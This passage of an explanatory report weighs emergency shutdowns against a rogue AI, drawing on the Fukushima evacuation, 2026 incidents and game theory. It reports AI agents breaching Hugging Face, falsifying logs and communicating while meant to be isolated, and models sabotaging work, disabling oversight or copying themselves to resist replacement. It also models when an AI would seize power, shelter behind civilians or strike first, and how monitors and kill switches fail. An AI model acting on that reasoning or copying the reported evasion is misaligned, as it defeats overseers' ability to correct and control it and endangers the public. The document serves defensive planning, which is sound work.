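| Everyone receives 20 millisieverts | 1,100, from radiation |
| Everyone receives 100 millisieverts | 5,800, from radiation |

The hurried evacuation shortened each resident's life by about 58 days on average, or about 11,000 days in total. Judging by the homes in Soma, the disaster would have caused about 880 of those lost days even without an evacuation. The remaining loss is still hundreds of times larger than the loss radiation would have caused.

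These three homes had the three highest increases in death rates among the five that Nomura and colleagues studied. Murakami and colleagues left out the other two because of their location and type, not their results, but the estimate is still likely to be too high for an average home. They couldn't estimate how many residents would have died while waiting 90 days with few medicines, or during a slower evacuation. The 27 days therefore don't include all the harm of staying.

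Hindsight explains only part of the gap. Nobody knew in March 2011 how much radiation would reach the homes, and the plant might have released far more. But even if the managers had known that everyone would receive 100 millisieverts, leaving in a hurry would have taken about twice as many days of life as the radiation from staying. Murakami and colleagues don't blame the managers, since they had no emergency plan and the situation seemed to be getting worse.

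The risks from radiation and evacuation also fell on different people. Staff would have lost 26 of the 27 days of life lost to radiation, because they were younger and had more years in which to develop cancer. Residents suffered nearly all the measured harm from the evacuation. Keeping frail people in place requires carers to stay with them and accept a danger without any benefit to themselves.

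### Did the whole evacuation cost more lives than it saved?

Fukushima Prefecture had recorded 2,350 disaster-related deaths by November 2025, according to its page *Damage caused by the earthquake and tsunami*. These people died later from indirect causes, such as stress and poor health while living as evacuees. Some would have died after the earthquake and tsunami even if the nuclear plant had been undamaged.

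Yoshimura, Sawano and colleagues examined 520 of these deaths in *Categorization of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma city after the Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2024). The average age was almost 83, and about half had been in a hospital or care home when the earthquake struck. About 95% had evacuated, and they had moved three times on average. Lung, heart and circulatory diseases caused about half the deaths. On average, people died 231 days after the earthquake, so a count that stopped after the first month would have missed most of them.

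The total, like the official counts after blackouts, depends on paperwork. A local committee certifies a death only if the family applies, and committees share no uniform standard. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues warn in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (2026) that the real number may be higher, but also note that committees have certified some deaths without a medical evaluation.

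Estimates of how many people the evacuation saved are also uncertain. In a computer model, radiation would have killed at most 245 more people without an evacuation, while officials at the time attributed about 600 deaths to the evacuation, according to Scientific American's *Computer Model Predicts Fewer Than 200 Deaths from Fukushima Radiation*. *Accounting for long-term doses* criticizes the same model for ignoring radioactive cesium, which stays in the environment for years and usually causes most of the later cancers. According to the UN Information Service (2021), a UN scientific committee said that no documented harm to residents' health could be directly attributed to the radiation. But most of the people in the greatest danger had left, so this doesn't show what would have happened if they had stayed.

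The evacuation very probably took far more years of life from the nursing home residents than it saved. It probably also killed more people than it saved across the whole region, but this depends on how many of the 2,350 deaths it caused and on a disputed radiation model. Moving healthy adults and children may well have been right even if moving bedridden patients in a hurry was wrong.

### Where the comparison with an AI fails

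Officials can measure radiation and learn who is in danger, but an AI might hide its location and plan around their response. A takeover could also do far more harm than the radiation, so a response that killed as many people as the evacuation did could still be well worth it if it stopped the takeover.

Evacuees from Fukushima could also reach working hospitals in other parts of Japan, while after a national blackout there might be nowhere better to go. The reactors really had released radiation, so the accident was not a false alarm. People overreacted because they paid too little attention to the harm evacuation would do.

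That kind of error could easily happen again. The government's instructions to shelter or leave the area disrupted supplies to hospitals and care homes, which made staying more dangerous, and some institutions then had to evacuate in a rush. A partial network shutdown could have the same effect if drivers and suppliers avoided the affected area. Local managers, not national leaders, chose to move the nursing home residents. Even a restrained government could lose control of the response if frightened companies and officials started shutting down systems on their own.

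### How people responded to the incidents of 2026

Tracing an attack to an AI can be slow, even for the AI's developer, which has the best possible access to the evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was nine days after the attack began, slightly longer than the week it took to trace the attack in RAND's story.

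The agents made this harder. Nearly 700 of them took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test scored them. Anyone who saw only the break-in could have taken it for the work of criminals or a foreign government.

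OpenAI responded by moving to contain the agents, and it later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Pausing training at one company doesn't cut off services to hospitals or households, so these measures were very unlikely to hurt anyone outside the company. They belong in Gruetzemacher's Class 0, the mildest class of containment.

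Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health data portal, VOA reported. A breach like that could prompt a riskier response, because doctors can't use a health system that has been taken offline to protect it.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get past controls, coordinate without permission and hide their tracks, and that people may take more than a week to understand what happened. We can learn little from them about how leaders would behave during a takeover attempt. OpenAI knew where its agents were running and could switch them off, and nobody had died, so there was little pressure to cut off power or networks. A government might react less calmly to 26 deaths in Los Angeles than to a break-in at a technology company.

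The known incidents are only the ones that somebody noticed. If an AI had escaped and covered its tracks, it wouldn't be among them, so a run of contained incidents can make containment look easier than it is.

### A warning channel between the United States and China

All four groups in the RAND exercise wanted a private line to China for dealing with a rogue AI. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to create one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China used "AI". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)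 reported that it would meet by November.

Earlier talks between the US and China had produced little. In Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

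In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as under development on November 12. The announcement left out most of what would make the channel useful. It gave no starting date and didn't explain which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

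Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

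A working channel could reduce the danger that one country blames the other for an AI's attack. If both were under attack, they could compare evidence before either mobilized. But a government can share only what it knows, and in July the United States could have told China nothing useful about who attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI worked it out. China would also have to decide whether to believe an American claim that a rogue AI had attacked Chinese networks, since the United States would have good reason to say the same if it had ordered the attack itself.

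The line might fail or carry forged messages. Participants in one of RAND's runs pointed out that a rogue AI on the scale they faced would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

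## Would the threat of such a response make an AI more or less violent?

The threat could make an AI more or less violent. An AI that would lose its power supply by attacking has a reason not to attack, but an AI that expects people to switch it off whatever it does has a reason to attack first. Nobody has observed an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover, so these claims rest on argument, and the numbers in this section are assumptions or invented examples.

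### What an AI would weigh

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares what an AI could expect from staying under human control with what it could expect from seizing control. In his model, the AI earns one unit of reward (progress toward whatever goal it has) in each period it runs. It values each period a little less than the one before, by a factor γ. Under human control, it faces a chance h in every period that people will shut it down for good, so staying is worth:

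1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − h))

If it seizes control at once, it loses the first period's reward and pays a one-off cost, but nobody can ever shut it down. Before subtracting that cost, seizing control is worth:

γ ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and h at 1%, staying is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99, so the AI would accept a loss of up to about 49 units to take over. With γ at 0.9 and h at 10%, it would accept a loss of only about 3.7 units. An AI that cared very little about the future wouldn't try to take over at all.

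Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but the chance of success is the main thing a defensive response could change. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, and that the only penalty is permanent shutdown if it does. With γ still at 0.99, the AI should try whenever its chance of success exceeds 1/99 of the value of staying.

| Chance of shutdown per period if the AI behaves | Value of staying | Chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile |
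|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

A strong defense deters the AI by lowering its chance of success. But if people are likely to shut the AI down anyway, even an attempt that will probably fail is worth making. A threat to shut down an AI that attacks therefore works best alongside a believable promise to leave it running if it doesn't. A government that reacted to every scare by shutting down cooperative AIs would weaken its deterrent.

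### What an AI needs people for

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. Advanced AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes specialists in several countries, and much of what they know isn't written down.

An AI might learn to do all this work itself. To be sure it could, it would have to practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but they would still have to learn each skill. One commenter objected that AI Impacts hadn't seriously tried to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so made the AI's task look harder than it is.

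This dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge. It could try to force or persuade the workers it needs to keep working. The threat of a shutdown is useful here because a shutdown would deprive the AI of electricity and computers even if it controlled the workers. *Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests deliberately preserving the dependence, for example by designing data centers that can't run without human staff.

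Nuclear deterrence offers a comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for when one nuclear power would gain by attacking another. Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation, and s the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a first strike pays when:

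V > D × (1 − s) ÷ s

Winning must be worth more than nine times the damage if s is 10%, but only more than a ninth of it if s is 90%. The same reasoning suggests that a threatened shutdown would deter an AI only if humans could still carry it out after the AI's first move. If one office had to give the order, the AI could focus on disabling that office.

### Making the threat believable

An AI might conclude that no government would black out its own country, and it could well be right. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for a shutdown would make the threat more believable, because leaders would be more willing to order one that people could survive. He also expects preparation to make a takeover harder to plan, since the AI would be less certain of winning. He limits the argument to deliberate takeover attempts, because a threat can't deter an accident.

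Governments could also make the threat believable by automating the decision to respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack killed or disabled the country's leaders. An automatic blackout would likewise give an AI less reason to kill the people who could order one.

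But automatic systems make mistakes that people may fail to correct. In 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane in the Iraq war, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. If an automatic system controlling a national grid made a similar mistake, a false alarm could kill thousands of people. Preparation is a slower way to make the threat believable, but it would also save lives if the threat failed.

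### Reasons to attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that threats would deter an AI under present law. An AI is its developer's property, and they expect developers to switch off or retrain any AI whose goals differ from the developers' own. If an AI already expects this, threatening it with more punishment adds almost no deterrence.

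In one game-theoretic model, humans and an AI can each attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever humans do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

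Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs, and they say the payoffs' relative sizes matter, not their exact values. They also acknowledge that other kinds of game are possible. If attacking a peaceful opponent had a payoff of 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. A reliable defensive response could lower the AI's payoff in this way, but humans would need a comparable reason not to attack a peaceful AI.

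Salib and Goldstein think that if an AI did attack, it would try to disempower humanity permanently. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would then have to fight everyone else. They think its targets could include anyone it expected to side with the developer, possibly all of humanity. If a government had threatened a blackout, the obvious early targets would be the leaders who could order it and the engineers who could carry it out.

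Salib and Goldstein cite two experiments in which, by their account, researchers told AIs that models with different goals would replace them. Some of the AIs made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another server. These results fit the idea that an AI may resist if it expects people to replace it. But the AIs weren't choosing whether to hurt anyone, and nobody had threatened them with a blackout, so the experiments don't show whether such a threat would make an AI more or less violent.

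### Sheltering behind civilians

An AI could also protect itself by making a shutdown too dangerous for civilians. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI's data centers may be inside cities. An AI could add to the danger by running on computers that hospitals or waterworks depend on. It wouldn't have to harm anyone itself, because the prospect of deaths from a shutdown would protect it.

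Countries at war sometimes spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians to lose. Goldstein notes that an AI may have no civilians, so people would have nothing comparable to threaten. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal that enemies publish a "price list" for attacks. For each city, humans could name a computing cluster they would destroy if the AI attacked that city. This might restrain an AI that needed the cluster, but one with many copies of itself elsewhere could accept the loss.

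Preparation would help here too. If a hospital can keep its patients alive through a shutdown, an AI gains little by hiding in its computers.

### Could weakening an AI make it deadlier?

A response that damaged an AI without defeating it might make it more violent, if weaker AIs need to kill more people to win, as Greenblatt suggests in his Redwood Research notes. He adds that having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass deaths, for instance from a pandemic.

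Greenblatt also suggests a reason for restraint. Sparing people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. An AI that depended on power workers would have a similar reason to spare them. But a long blackout could remove that reason by making the workers useless to the AI, at least until someone restored the power.

These points don't show that a weaker AI would kill more people overall. It might want to kill more but be able to kill fewer, and it might not attempt a takeover at all. The danger is greatest if the response leaves the AI able to cause mass deaths but no longer able to win without causing them.

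### Why two sides might fight when both would lose

Wars destroy things that both sides could have shared, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein applies this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to humans and AIs of roughly human ability.

Suppose humanity and the AI each have a 50% chance of winning everything in a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, so any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is at least as good as war for both sides. The deal could cover computing power or the AI's freedom, for example.

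The two sides might not find such a deal if they disagreed about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans think it has only a 20% chance. The AI won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Humans expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from a war, so they won't offer the AI more than 36%.

Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. They have never fought before, and an AI's test scores are weak evidence of how it would do in a war. Some people may assume that an AI can't be a serious opponent, and either side might bluff.

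Secrecy makes each side more likely to underestimate the other, because each hides some of its greatest strengths. To be deterred, the AI has to know that people can shut it down, but the more it knows about how they would do it, the better it can prepare. The AI likewise can't prove that it has hidden copies without helping people find them.

Some stakes are also hard to divide, such as whether an AI has a working off-switch. Goldstein adds that accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, so humans could later demand more and it would be less able to refuse. Letting an AI improve itself creates the opposite problem, because even a limited right to do so would make it stronger.

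### How a broken promise starts a war

A deal can also fail because one side couldn't be held to it later. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the war destroys a tenth of both years' resources, and the winner takes the remaining 180. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but would have a 90% chance next year.

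By attacking now, humans can expect:

0.8 × 180 = 144

To persuade them to wait, the AI could offer them all 100 units this year. But next year it could expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 from a war, so it wouldn't settle for less than that, and humans would get at most 19. The most they can get by waiting is:

100 + 19 = 119

So humans attack this year, although a deal could leave both sides better off. If humans got 154 units over the two years and the AI got 46, each would have 10 more than it could expect from war. But the AI would have to give humans 54 of those units next year, when it would be strong enough to refuse.

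The AI can do the same arithmetic and anticipate the attack. If striking first would raise its chance of winning this year from 20% to 40%, it could expect 72 units instead of 36. It therefore has a reason to strike before humans do, and humans have a reason to act sooner still, even if neither side is reckless or misinformed.

Slower progress in AI could prevent this war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 30% next year, humans could get up to 73 units that year, for a total of 173, so they would do better to wait. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. He thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous.

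In this example, humans would be reluctant to use a ruinous response first. If the war would destroy half of everything instead of a tenth, they could expect only 80 units from attacking, while a deal could give them up to 155. Preparing to survive the response makes the threat more believable, but it also gives the AI more reason to fear an unprovoked shutdown. Critics of missile defenses raised a similar objection during the Cold War.

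Salib and Goldstein would make peace more valuable by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because whichever side was destroyed couldn't sue to enforce it. But smaller trades, such as computing power for a cancer drug, could give both sides something to lose. They don't think a simple right not to be shut down would work, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful. Their plan also requires people to have something AIs would want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true for longer than many expect, even after AIs become better than people at every valuable task.

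### When the threat stops working

Deterrence weakens as AIs replace human workers. An AI with its own robots, power plants and chip factories would lose little if people stopped working, and it might be able to defend them against a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. Well before then, hospitals and farms might come to rely on AI, so a shutdown would kill more people even as it became less of a threat to the AI.

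An AI that didn't value its own survival would also be hard to deter. AI Impacts compares this case to murder-suicide. Most goals give an AI some reason to survive, since it can't pursue them after a shutdown, but an AI that could finish its task before the power went off wouldn't have that reason. Gruetzemacher worries that AIs may take large risks if they know they will soon be replaced. An AI might also accept a shutdown if it expected a hidden copy to carry on later.

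Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a superintelligence would most likely wipe out humanity, according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* on the book's website. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". If everyone died that quickly, nobody would have time to order a shutdown, so the threat of one wouldn't deter the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would act on earlier warnings. *Can we just pull the plug?*, also on the website, says AI companies found reasons to dismiss incidents in which models planned to steal their own files.

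AI Impacts replies that an AI wouldn't win by killing everyone if it then ran out of electricity and chips. An AI with long-term goals would have to become self-sufficient first, which might take time and leave signs that people could notice. But it could behave well until it was ready to attack. Against such an AI, the threat of a shutdown would only delay an attack, and the delay would help only if people noticed what the AI was building.

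## Should response plans be built to limit civilian deaths?

Before a crisis, a government can decide which services to keep running during a shutdown, how long the shutdown may last, and where people will get food and medicine. Published plans for responding to a loss of control of an AI contain little of this. They mostly cover how to detect the incident, who should be in charge, and how to stop the AI quickly.

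### Plans written by researchers

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, write escalation procedures and practice them. Its main recommendations don't address deaths that containment might cause. Flexible measures would help limit those deaths, because operators could narrow or reverse a shutdown that was doing too much harm, but acting rapidly could add to them by leaving less time to warn hospitals.

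Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, sort incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. They think society may accept substantial sacrifices to avoid even an incident that people could eventually contain. Their report doesn't cover the details of emergency planning, but it calls for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans", which would also be easier to enact by mistake.

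Their advice on deploying AI might do more to protect civilians. Before an AI is given a job, they suggest checking whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical national infrastructure, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. The AI should also get only the permissions it needs. If fewer hospitals and waterworks depend on an AI, fewer people lose a vital service when someone shuts it down.

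Gruetzemacher describes two other efforts. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND outline response planning with a focus on institutions and governance, and researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, examine gaps in how the UK government would handle a loss of control. Both deal more with who may order a shutdown than with how people would survive one.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus less on winning the race to advanced AI and more on avoiding disaster on the way. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, which should discourage rivals from attacking it. This resilience is meant for data centers rather than patients, and it could make containment harder, because a data center that can keep running through an enemy attack may also be harder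 for its own government to shut down.

Among these plans, only Gruetzemacher's makes surviving the shutdown a goal in its own right. He names food, medicines and power as priorities but leaves the details to future work. He also doubts that governments already have adequate plans. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of preparation, but he says the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

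### Laws and government plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This could help civilians if it brings AI incidents under the same arrangements for shelter, food and medical care as other emergencies. But the listing alone doesn't determine what officials would shut down or whom they would protect.

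California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, points out that reporting an incident is different from responding to one, and that the US has no federal plan for when an AI crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Britain has debated a shutdown power in more detail. In spring 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the idea but that the government had not endorsed it.

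The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers order a data center, or an AI system running in it, to shut down if an AI-related breach posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Before reopening, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. If officials closed a site because its operator had disobeyed, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

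These safeguards protect Parliament and the operators more than the public. The amendment sets no time limit on a shutdown and doesn't list services that must keep running. A shutdown could cause large-scale disruption to essential services, which the amendment itself counts as a catastrophic risk, but ministers wouldn't have to weigh that disruption against the risk the shutdown is meant to prevent.

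The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords later called for a similar power. The headline refers to Britain's reliance on foreign technology, which matters for civilians too. If another country shut down its data centers to contain an AI, British hospitals that used them could lose their records without any British minister having a say.

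The government resisted the Lords' proposal, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on October 19 the government put forward its own amendment, which would help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The amendment could prevent some emergencies, but it is not a plan for surviving a shutdown.

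### How companies would stop their own models

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how it responds to dangerous behavior by its agents. Axios reported in September 2026 that an AI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

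Pausing by default makes sense for research models, because the only harm from a false alarm is some lost work. It would be much riskier for a model that a hospital uses to set drug doses. None of the arrangements Axios describes provides for customers who depend on a model that has stopped.

Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitoring detects sabotage. It ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each, and the monitoring caught about half the malicious behavior. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in every run. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only ones who can stop a deliberate loss of control before it spreads beyond one site. Each attack they miss therefore makes a broader shutdown more likely.

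MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a more precise tool. Its Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything in one company's account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim. The switch can't stop an AI running outside the systems it manages.

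### What a harm-limiting plan would contain

| Element | Deaths it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down specific systems before general ones | Deaths from every kind of lost service | Fails if nobody knows where the AI is |
| List of services to keep running | Patients and others cut off from hospitals, water or emergency calls | Planners may omit something the listed services need |
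| Separate AI computing from hospital and utility systems | People who lose care because an AI shares their hospital's computers | Expensive to change once systems are in use |
| Manual operation | Deaths from failed water, power and hospital controls | Needs enough trained staff |
| Local power for water and hospitals | Hospital and dialysis patients, people without clean water | Fuel runs out |
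| Stocks of medicine | People with diabetes, epilepsy, heart disease and similar conditions | Medicines expire |
| Emergency food production | Deaths from hunger in a shutdown lasting months | Too slow for the first weeks |
| Communication without the internet | People who can't call an ambulance | Carries few messages |
| Time limits | Deaths from a shutdown that nobody gets around to ending | The AI may wait for the limit |
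| Order of restoration | People who die waiting for power or water to return | May reconnect the AI |

California's wildfire shutoffs are the closest thing to a trial of a planned shutdown. Utilities there sometimes cut the power in high winds so that their lines won't start fires. In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses. Over three shutoffs that autumn, it failed to warn about 50,000 customers, including more than 1,000 who had registered medical needs, and the state's regulator later fined it $106 million.

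PG&E then installed more switches so that it could cut off smaller sections of its network. It estimated that its 2020 shutoffs affected about half as many customers as they would have a year earlier, though that figure doesn't measure deaths. PG&E knew which lines were dangerous, and defenders could benefit from similar switches around data centers only if they knew which data centers the AI was using.

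Listing the services to keep running is hard because they depend on each other. During Texas's 2021 blackout, utilities cut power to some gas facilities whose owners hadn't registered them as critical. Power plants needed that gas, so the cuts made the power shortage worse. RAND warns that damage to one infrastructure system can spread to others, and that leaders would have to decide what to deal with first.

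RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* describes a template for contingency plans based on national critical functions, the things a country must be able to do, such as supply water. These functions are a better starting point than a list of industries because planners can work backward from supplying water to the electricity, chemicals and staff it needs.

The wiring also limits which sites can keep their power. Britain's rules for rationing electricity let vital sites apply for protection from planned cuts, but generally only if engineers can leave them connected while cutting off their neighbors. A hospital that shares a line with a data center would need a new connection or its own generators to keep its power when the data center is cut off.

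Disconnecting computers raises a similar problem. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers are compromised. That default is sensible for an AI data center, but it could kill people if the same breaker controlled a hospital's network. The data center and the hospital network would need separate breakers and, preferably, separate buildings.

Local power sources need fuel or a way to recharge. American accreditation rules require hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but not necessarily to store that much fuel. Since 2021, Texas has required many water utilities to plan how they would maintain water pressure during power cuts lasting more than a day. Solar panels and batteries could make local power last longer, though a large hospital would probably have to reduce its services to run on them for long.

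Finland requires drug companies and health services to hold between three and ten months' supply of many essential medicines. Switzerland requires companies to keep several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and medicines, at a cost of roughly 10 to 15 francs per resident a year. These programs show that a rich country can afford large stocks. It is still unclear how many people would survive a shutdown, because neither country has had to distribute its stocks without power or networks.

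People would rely on stored food first, but a shutdown lasting many months would also require new ways of producing food. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on that research, which includes ideas such as growing mushrooms on wood and making protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The bacteria would be little use if containment had shut down the factories needed to make the protein, so a plan for an AI takeover attempt would need methods that work without industry.

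Hospitals and ambulances would need radios that work without the internet, and people who know how to use them. After Hurricane Helene cut off parts of North Carolina in 2024, amateur radio operators relayed requests for help. Smith and colleagues reported that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. Radio can't carry everything a hospital normally sends, so planners would also have to decide whose messages go first.

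Time limits could require leaders to justify a shutdown again every few days, preferably to someone who hadn't ordered it. Ending the shutdown automatically if they failed to do so would be risky, because an AI that knew the deadline could stay quiet until then. A safer rule would require a new decision by the deadline but wouldn't restore any connections automatically.

By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all of it within five days. But that standard is for an ordinary blackout, in which everyone wants the power back as soon as possible. After containment, each computer might have to restart in what Gruetzemacher calls a safe mode while people checked it for the AI. Water pumps that can run by hand could restart before those checks were finished.

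### A region without power for ten days

Suppose a government blacks out a region of 5 million people for ten days. The example compares the extra deaths with and without stocks of medicine and local power for water systems and hospitals.

| Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|
| The region has 5 million people, and 125 die on a normal day | Invented population, average US death rate |
| Deaths rise by 28% on days 1 to 3 | Estimate from New York's 2003 blackout |
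| Deaths double on days 4 to 10, as generators run out of fuel and taps run dry | Invented |
| From day 4, half of the extra deaths are due to failed water systems and hospital power | Invented |
| From day 4, a fifth of the extra deaths are due to missed medicines | Invented |
| Local power prevents 80% of deaths from failed water systems and hospital power | Invented |
| Stocks prevent half of the deaths from missed medicines | Invented |

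Without either measure, the blackout causes:

(3 × 125 × 0.28) + (7 × 125) = 105 + 875 = 980 extra deaths

Local power prevents 875 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 350 of them. Stocks of medicine prevent 875 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 88.

| Measures in place | Extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Neither | 980 |
| Stocks of medicine | about 890 |
| Local power for water and hospitals | 630 |
| Both | about 540 |

The least certain assumption is how far deaths rise after the third day. If deaths stayed 28% above normal, the two measures together would save about 120 people. If they rose to four times the normal level, the measures would save about 1,300. Adding the two effects may also be too simple. Evidence from Texas nursing homes suggests that losing water and power together is much worse than losing either alone, so keeping the water running might save more people than the example assumes.

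In this example, neither measure helps anyone during the first three days. People on home ventilators would need batteries, and people in very hot or cold homes would need somewhere safe to go. A plan that focused on hospitals could fail to prevent many of the earliest deaths.

### Would leaders be readier to act?

The simplest argument for a harm-limiting plan is that fewer people would die in any given shutdown. Planning has reduced harm to civilians in other settings. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) reports that over the previous 20 years, the United States and its allies showed they could do more to protect civilians in war than they had been doing. But such efforts need lasting support, and in 2025 the US Defense Department moved to close the center it had created for this work.

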